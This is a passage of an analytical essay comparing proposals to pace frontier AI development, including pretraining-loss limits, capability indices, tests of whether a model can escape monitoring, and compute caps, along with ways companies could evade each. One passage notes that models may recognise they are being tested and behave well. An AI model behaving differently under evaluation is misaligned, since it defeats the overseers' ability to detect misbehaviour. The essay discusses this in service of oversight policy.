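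The backlog could be large. If effective compute rose ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a company that spent two years at the limit could train its next model with 81 times the effective compute of its last one.

Pachocki's plan for successive limits partly addresses this problem. After meeting the first safety milestone, developers could advance only to the next limit, so the public would not receive the whole backlog of gains at once. But developers might reach that limit almost immediately. The pace of development would then depend on how long each safety milestone took to meet, and the limits would do little to spread the gains over time.

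Stein-Perlman doubts that the milestones would work, because nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. This objection applies to almost any conditional pause, but it is stronger when the milestone is vague. Developers could build a successor to today's monitors and still disagree about whether it was good enough.

### Kaplan's alternative

Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred tests of ability over loss but had not named a concrete alternative. Four days later, Kaplan published one that would keep tracking loss and add three measures: a capability index for models after post-training, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep supporting outside evaluators who audit developers.

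The index addresses the objection about reinforcement learning, because o3 would score above GPT-4.5. Its main drawback is that it is measured later, when the model is finished and staff may already be using it. A company could also keep the score low by holding back some post-training until after the test. An index limit would need a forecast or a safety margin, and forecasts of large jumps in ability are not very reliable.

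Tests of whether a model can escape monitoring address the concern more directly than a limit on pretraining loss, which treats every advance as equally suspect. They measure whether the developer could still catch a model that misbehaved. The tests can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well as a result, and Pachocki expects models to get better at this.

The remaining measure concerns the company more than the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic intends to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk teams'. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor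 the published figures.

METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic shows how such an audit can work. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on anything Anthropic had redacted. The public could not check those conclusions and had to trust METR's judgement, though this is better than trusting only the company's.

According to oaoage, Kaplan considers the evidence so far preliminary and circumstantial, and thinks no firm science of alignment exists yet. Pachocki's proposal was interesting because it set a single number that everyone would promise not to cross, and Kaplan's alternative has no such number. A company with several conflicting measures has more information, but it can also more easily justify continuing development.

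### Limiting computing power instead

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company cut the share of its computing power that goes to making AI more capable, and use the rest to serve customers, improve safety or both. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% of computing power goes to serving customers.

To make this checkable, a company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and which code and data it used. It would convert the hours to a common unit, because chips differ in speed. It would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would verify the report.

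It is hard to decide which jobs count as capabilities activities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does. They want to exempt some safety work and product development, but would rather count a harmless project by mistake than miss one that speeds up progress. They ignore jobs that use very little computing power, which keeps the scheme manageable but exempts small, clever experiments.

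Dean and Larsen worry most that companies might run work on outside machines that the logs don't cover, or label capabilities work as something else. They admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, a reported share of 20% could be as high as 26%.

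| Measure | What it tracks | Who could verify it | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Prediction of text before post-training | An auditor with the model and a secret text | Raise the loss on purpose, or relabel pretraining |
| Capability index | Test results of the finished model | An auditor who runs the tests | Hold back post-training until after the test |
| Tests of escaping monitoring | Whether oversight would catch misbehaviour | An auditor with the model and its monitors | Choose weak tests |
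| AI's contribution to research | How much AI speeds up the next model | An auditor with access to staff and records | Choose a favourable definition, or withhold evidence |
| Compute cap | Computing power spent on improving AI | An auditor with complete logs | Use outside machines, or relabel the work |

A compute cap covers experiments, pretraining and reinforcement learning, so a company couldn't escape it by moving effort from one to another. The company would also build up less of a research backlog. For these reasons, Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps to limits on models, and considers a compulsory wait before companies use a new model the next best option.

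But a cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities gets weaker as the total grows. Lowering the share from 66% to 20% cuts the amount by a factor of 3.3. If a company's total computing power triples each year, as in Anthropic's example, the amount used for capabilities will return to its earlier level after about 13 months. Progress would still be slower than without a cap, but the share would have to keep shrinking to hold the amount steady.

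Better methods also let a company do more with the same chips. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, who was unsure that loss was the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for a large part of the recent acceleration. If a new method halved the compute needed to reach a given loss, a company could train a model to a lower loss with no change in its compute log.

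Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They judged it good but worse than other ways of slowing development, which is unsurprising because Larsen also co-wrote the compute proposal. They would still consider including limits on loss alongside other measures in the best overall scheme.
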